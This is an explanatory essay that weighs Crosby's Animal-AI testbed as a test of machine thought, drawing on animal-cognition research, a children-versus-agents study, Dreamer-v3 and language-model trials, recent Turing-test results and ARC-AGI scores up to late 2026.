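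The last objection is that the account is too centred on biology. Crosby accepted that this would be a fair criticism of a test of general intelligence, but said he had not proposed one. He expected that we will only ever recognise thought in systems whose behaviour we can interpret as purposeful, and he thought it sensible to look for it in a world with physics like ours.

That is a claim about what people can recognise, and it leaves open what thought is. A machine could fail every test and still think in some way that has nothing to do with moving through space. So failure, as in the imitation game, is weak evidence that a machine doesn't think. A pass won't persuade a critic who believes that only living brains can think. Crosby assumes that cognition can exist in a system without neurons, which is still an active question in cognitive science, as *Integrating levels of explanation* notes.

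### What does a pass show?

Researchers who study animals disagree about how to interpret success even on a single task. Crosby's main example was the Aesop's Fable task. Food floats on water in a fixed container, just out of the animal's reach, and the animal can get it by dropping in nearby stones until the water rises. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues reported in 2014 that crows can do this. According to Torresan and Baltieri, the birds seem to attend to relevant details such as an object's size and whether it is hollow.

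Crows that drop stones into water to bring food within reach may not understand why this works. Crosby imagined a frustrated bird that happens to drop something heavy into the container. The food comes closer, and the bird learns to repeat the action without knowing anything about water. Psychologists call this associative learning, in which an animal links one event with another, or an action with its result. Crosby told IEEE Spectrum about a control in which the bird has both stones and pieces of cork, which float and don't raise the water. Crows learn to use the stones, so they aren't dropping in objects indiscriminately, but a bird could also learn this by trying both and sticking with what works.

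Crosby therefore described a stricter case. An animal meets the problem for the first time, with one container of water and one of sand, and food on top of each. It pauses, picks up a stone and drops it in the water. He thought this animal would be showing that it could think. The case is convincing because the animal gets it right before it has had any chance to learn from the result.

The associative explanation is especially awkward for Crosby because reinforcement learning, which most entrants used, is similar to associative learning. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, calls it a paradox that researchers in animal cognition play down how much flexible behaviour associative learning can produce, while associative models in AI beat humans at chess. If an associative explanation were enough to show that a crow isn't thinking, it would seem to rule out thinking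 in almost any agent trained by reward, whatever its score.

We can resolve this by no longer treating "associative" and "thinking" as opposites. An experiment on rats shows how unclear the distinction has become. The rats first get food after a light and a tone together, and later after the light alone. They then respond less to the tone, although they haven't heard it in the meantime. Standard associative models can't explain this, because they change the strength of a cue's link to food only when the cue is present. Theorists have revised the models to explain it, but according to Torresan and Baltieri, the revisions require such sophisticated processing that it is unclear whether the models are still associative. On this view, to decide whether an agent thinks, we need to know what it learned, not just that it learned by reward.

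Crosby responded to these disputes by arguing that AI is much easier to test than animals. Animal studies often have few subjects, and researchers have an incentive to report the one unusually clever animal. With an artificial agent, they can run hundreds of tests without a break, reset the agent as often as necessary, and easily repeat each test in many variations.

This deals with luck and selective reporting, but not with the problem that quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. In the simpler counting tests, for example, an agent can choose correctly by comparing how densely the food is packed, and it would do so just as reliably in the thousandth run as in the first. A new test helps if the two explanations predict different results on it. The testbed includes some tests like this. In one, pieces of food move out of sight to join others, and the agent has to choose three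 hidden pieces over one visible piece and one hidden piece. Comparing only what is in view would lead it to the wrong side.

A large and varied set of tests does make some explanations less plausible. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call argued this way about chimpanzees. They said that a sceptic who explains chimpanzees' behaviour by learned rules needs a separate rule for each experiment, while the idea that chimpanzees understand something about other minds explains them all. One could likewise say that an agent that passed 900 unseen tests is more likely to have a general model of its world than hundreds of separate tricks. But the argument is weaker for machines, because a large network with tens of millions of steps of practice could learn a great many tricks.

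In 2022, Alex Taylor and colleagues proposed signature testing, in which researchers look beyond success to the whole pattern of an animal's behaviour, including its errors, limits and biases. Studies with a transparent tube show how errors can distinguish between animals that all eventually succeed. The animal has to push food out of the tube with a stick without dropping it into a trap. A few capuchin monkeys learned to do this after long trial and error, but they kept making the same kind of mistake. Some chimpanzees chose the correct end almost immediately, even when the arrangement changed, though researchers dispute what this proves.

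The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar case to AI researchers in her 2025 NeurIPS keynote, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She gave six principles, drawn largely from research on babies and animals. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, run control experiments to test rival explanations, and vary the test items. They should also be curious about mechanisms, separate what a system can do from how it performs on a particular task, and study failures. She still argued that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

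Crosby's testbed does well on variation and has some useful controls, but the pass mark doesn't show how an agent solved a task or what kinds of error it makes. One of Mitchell's examples shows how long it can take to find out what a success means. In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet trying to climb a hill, with one character helping it up and another pushing it down. Almost all the infants then reached for the helper, and the researchers, who had run controls, interpreted this as a preference for kind behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce, the infants' preference moved with it. The first group's lead author disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Any of the testbed's 300 tasks could contain a similar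 unnoticed cue, and repeating the task would not reveal it.

Failures can mislead as well. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe early studies in which dogs could not find food that an experimenter had moved in a container and left behind a screen. This seemed to show that dogs lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Later work found that the container was distracting them, and several other measures now suggest that dogs do have it. Even when animals clearly succeed, we may not know how they do it. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about how animals and infants keep track of hidden objects, so we can't simply use the animal studies to explain how an agent passes the same task.

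Researchers can at least examine the inside of an artificial agent directly. Torresan and Baltieri suggest training agents on Animal-AI tasks, comparing their behaviour with that of animals, and then measuring how well an agent's internal representation separates different causes. For instance, an agent that represents a box's position separately from its colour has a better basis for predicting what will happen when it pushes the box. No way of measuring this separation is widely accepted yet.

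## How have children and later AI systems done, and what does progress through language show?

Crosby passed every test in the Animal-AI testbed himself, but he had helped to design it. In 2022 Voudouris and colleagues, including Crosby, gave 40 of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 agents from the 2019 competition. Researchers have since tested a newer reinforcement-learning agent and three language models in the same arena, and none did as well as the children. But outside the arena, language models have passed Turing tests and nearly solved the puzzles that Crosby considered the best rival to his own tests.

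### Forty tests as a children's game

The researchers chose four tasks at random from each of the ten levels, limited to those that would run in a web browser. The children played at home with the arrow keys, after a two-minute video and as many practice rounds as they liked. They had twice as long per task as the agents, to allow for slower reactions and the difficulty of seeing things on a screen. The researchers excluded children and agents that did badly on the four easiest tasks. That removed 7 of 59 children but 24 of 54 agents, so the comparison included only the stronger agents, just over half of them.

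The children's mean accuracy was 0.61 and the agents' was 0.34. Accuracy here is the share of available points a player collected. A player could score 0.5 by collecting half the points in every task without passing any of them, so we can't compare 0.34 with the 40 per cent of tests that the top agents passed in 2019.

Children and agents did not differ significantly on the two easiest levels, food retrieval and simple preferences. The children did significantly better on the other eight. The gap was widest for static obstacles, where a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child only about 3 per cent of the time (counting ties as half). The figure was about 5 per cent for object permanence and 25 per cent for tool use, where it was higher mainly because the children also found the tasks hard.

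The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, both scored at the 22nd percentile of the children overall, but their scores were very uneven. Ironbar was at the 97th percentile on food retrieval but at the 1st on the generalisation level, which repeats earlier kinds of task with changed colours and shapes. In one delayed gratification task ironbar succeeded and Trrrrr failed, while in a version where the lights went out Trrrrr succeeded and ironbar failed. Voudouris and colleagues suggest that neither agent had a general ability to wait for a better reward, and that something about the exact layout helped each of them on one task.

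The study gives mixed support to Crosby's claim that known thinkers can pass his tests. Each of the 40 tasks was solved by at least six of the 52 children, so none is impossible for a child at a keyboard. But six is a low minimum for a test meant to set a low bar, and the children's average accuracy was below the average pass mark.

Some of the difficulty came from the simulation. Human infants can pull a string to bring something closer at around 42 weeks, yet these much older children did poorly on the two string-pulling tasks. The agent in the arena can't pull anything, so it has to push one end of a large hook while facing away from the food, or reverse into the hook, and the player can't see the whole hook at once. Experience with video games also seems to have mattered. The children's results fell into two loose groups, and a child's group was linked to how often they played games with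 a joystick. (In their discussion, the researchers credit keyboard games instead, but that link was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.) The main analysis showed no significant differences between age groups, though with only 7 to 16 children of each age, the researchers could easily have missed one.

The extra time makes the size of the gap between the children and the agents uncertain. If the game still deducted 1/*T* of a point per step, doubling the time limit also halved the penalty per step, which would raise the children's accuracy even if they moved no better. No investigator was present, so a parent or sibling could have helped. These differences don't plausibly explain a gap as large as the one on static obstacles, where the two top agents kept driving into a transparent block with food visible behind it.

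### A newer agent that had practised the tests

Dreamer-v3 is a reinforcement-learning system that learns a predictive model of its surroundings and uses that model to choose actions, which makes it a natural candidate for Crosby's approach. It had achieved the best results of its time in the video game Minecraft. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues tried it on the full testbed and published the work as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2025.

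They trained it for 25 million steps on 64 by 64 pixel images. Training began with food retrieval, and they added a level every two million steps until it was practising one variant of each of the 300 tasks. They then trained it for five million more steps on that full set, so it had seen a third of the testbed before they tested it.

On four of the ten levels (food retrieval, preferences, generalisation and internal modelling), Dreamer-v3 beat an agent that moved at random. On the other six, including object permanence and causal reasoning, it did not clearly do better than chance. Its total score would have placed it 25th out of 64 in the 2019 competition, two places above a simple hand-written program. The standard version of the algorithm that the 2019 winner customised, trained in the same way as Dreamer-v3, would have come 61st, one place below the random agent.

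These results reflect the training more than the limits of reinforcement learning. The same basic algorithm came first in 2019 after 70 million steps of practice in arenas that its designer kept adjusting, but 61st here after 25 million steps on the tests themselves. The hardest tasks were also included only for the last seven million steps, which allowed about 23,000 steps per task, or fewer than 50 full-length attempts of 500 steps. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues accept that more training and a better curriculum could raise the scores. Still, Dreamer-v3 had practised the tasks it failed, so its low score can't be due to the test secrecy that made the 2019 competition hard.

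### Language models in the arena

In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three language models that accept images, control the agent in the same 40 tasks as the children's study. They ran each model three times on each task.

A model controlled the agent by writing short scripts with three commands. "Go" moved the agent a given distance, "Turn" rotated it a given number of degrees, and "Think" let the model describe the scene and plan. The model then received one image of the arena after the script finished, and wrote the next script. It could write at most 30 scripts per attempt because each one cost money.

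The models passed some of the tests in the first two levels and very few after that. They did not beat the top ten competition agents on any level, and the children did better than the models on all ten levels. The researchers then added an illustrated worked example to the instructions and repeated the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on two of them, Gemini got worse on two, and Claude improved on one and got worse on another.

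It is hard to tell how much of this was poor physical reasoning and how much was poor steering. The software rounded every turn down to a multiple of six degrees, so a model that chose exactly the right angle could still be five degrees off. Over 20 units, that puts it about 1.7 units off course, enough for a ball one unit across to miss another of the same size. The children and the 2019 agents could correct their course after every step, but a language model had to finish its script first. Mecattaf and colleagues often saw the models almost line up with the food, overshoot it and then spend further scripts turning round. A model that turned 180 degrees in one go could also fail to see food 90 degrees to its right, because it never saw the view in between. It would also fail to see a ball roll behind a wall while a script was running, which some of the object permanence tests require the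 player to notice.

The models also had no practice in the arena and started each task afresh, while the children could learn from one task to the next. So the study shows that these three models could not do the tests through this interface, but it is weak evidence that they lacked the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

Nobody seems to have run the Animal-AI tests on a later language model in 2025 or 2026. All three models in the study are now more than two years old, and the results below show how much their age matters.

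### Machines that pass for people

When Crosby wrote in 2020 that the top-down approach had failed to produce a thinking machine, no program had passed a serious version of the imitation game, but that has since changed. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran with nearly 500 people. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, knowing that one was a machine, and had to pick the human after five minutes.

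Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split, and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. The models could still pass when conversations lasted 15 minutes.

The two successful models had instructions to play a character with a particular way of writing. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 passed as human only 36 per cent of the time and LLaMa 38 per cent. Interrogators therefore identified GPT-4.5 correctly 64 per cent of the time, which is still within the 70 per cent limit Turing forecast.

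Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which makes up much less of the training data than English. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote its own instructions for passing as a person. Judges could ask anything, had no time limit and asked about five questions on average. Of their verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

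Segersven and Henttonen counted this result as a pass because it did not differ significantly from chance, but that kind of pass is easier to get in a small study. With 33 decided games, the judges' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. When judges relied on style, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they looked for a personal history or for known weaknesses of language models. Judges based their decision on whether a player seemed to have a body and senses in only 14 of the 178 rounds, and they did no better than chance in those.

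These details lend some support to Crosby's claim that the imitation game is only as good as its judges, since these judges often went by cues that have little to do with thinking. Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as people do, and that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The passes are therefore poor evidence that the models think, but they undermine the idea that decades of failure had shown the imitation game to be an unproductive goal for engineers.

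### The test Crosby thought the best rival

Crosby compared the testbed with other AI testing environments. Some, such as CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, generate new test levels automatically, but they use the same process that generates the training levels. Others, such as DeepMind Lab and the Minecraft-based Malmo, let researchers build their own tests, but their makers did not offer them as an answer to Turing's question. He thought the best existing alternative was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

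Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to put the strip of colour that lies underneath on top. Crosby liked that the puzzles were varied and that 200 of them were secret. The best entry in the first competition had solved only about 20 per cent of the unseen puzzles, by searching through combinations of 142 transformations that its author had compiled by hand.

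Crosby thought ARC might set the bar too high, since some of its puzzles were tricky even for people. He also doubted that abstract thought can be separated from perception and action, and ARC is relevant to thinking only if it can. He added that a program might solve ARC in a very different way from a person, and thought this less likely for an agent that solved Animal-AI.

The first doubt looks weaker now. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, two to ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The children's study established about as much for Animal-AI.

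AI scores have risen enormously. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the grids with interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. These are some of the scores that ARC Prize's *Results* listed in the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 (original) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
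| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 15 October | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

AI systems came to beat the games very quickly. As recently as 24 July 2026, the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

The way a model is connected to the games also makes a large difference to its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. The controls in the 2024 Animal-AI study were much cruder, so its scores could easily have understated the models' ability by a good deal.

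### Two readings of the 2020 judgement

On one reading, Crosby gave up on language too early. He thought it more likely that language is built on a physical understanding of the world than the reverse, at least in the thinkers we know of. Yet systems trained first on language now solve the abstract puzzles that he took seriously as a rival test. They also seem to build models of unfamiliar environments and plan with them, an ability he associated with perception and action. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's workings as logical rules in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

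On the other reading, none of this is relevant to what Crosby cared about. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games "isolate abstract reasoning". A player doesn't have to judge whether a ball will roll off a ramp or find a way round a transparent wall. Skill on one test also may not carry over to another. In the table, Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 per cent on the original puzzles but under 3 per cent on the games.

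Tests that ask models about physical scenes give this second reading some support. In January, *PhysicsMind* (2026) reported that models' accuracy on mechanics questions ranged from 25 per cent, about the level of guessing, to 85 per cent. GPT-5 had the best overall scores on balance and on levers, with 70 per cent on each. In October, *PhysVista* (2026) tested whether models could perceive a physical situation in real and AI-generated videos, reason about how it would develop and judge whether it was plausible. It found that they were good at recognising what was in a scene but that their physical intelligence was still incomplete. However, both papers tested question answering, and an agent may be able to get round a wall even if it cannot explain a lever. The January figures are also old for a field in which the ARC-AGI-3 record rose from 30 to 100 per cent in four months.

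The first reading is right about abstract reasoning, where the evidence is now very strong. The question is still open for physical abilities, because nobody has published an experiment in which a current model controls the agent step by step in new, secret arenas.

Even a perfect score in that experiment would not clearly favour one approach, because current models don't fit Crosby's division. His complaint that symbolic AI had not produced a thinking machine is still true, and the recent successes came from other methods. Language models learn by prediction, as organisms do in the theory of active inference that Crosby favoured, although they mainly predict text. Many now train on images as well, and developers refine them with reinforcement learning.

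*Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, shows how far the two approaches have merged. NVIDIA took models that handle both language and images, trained them further on material about the physical world, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models reason in words about a scene and state what a robot or other agent should do next. Both stages of physical training significantly improved the models' results on NVIDIA's own tests of physical common sense. That fits Crosby's view that physical skills need their own training, although in these models it came after training on language.
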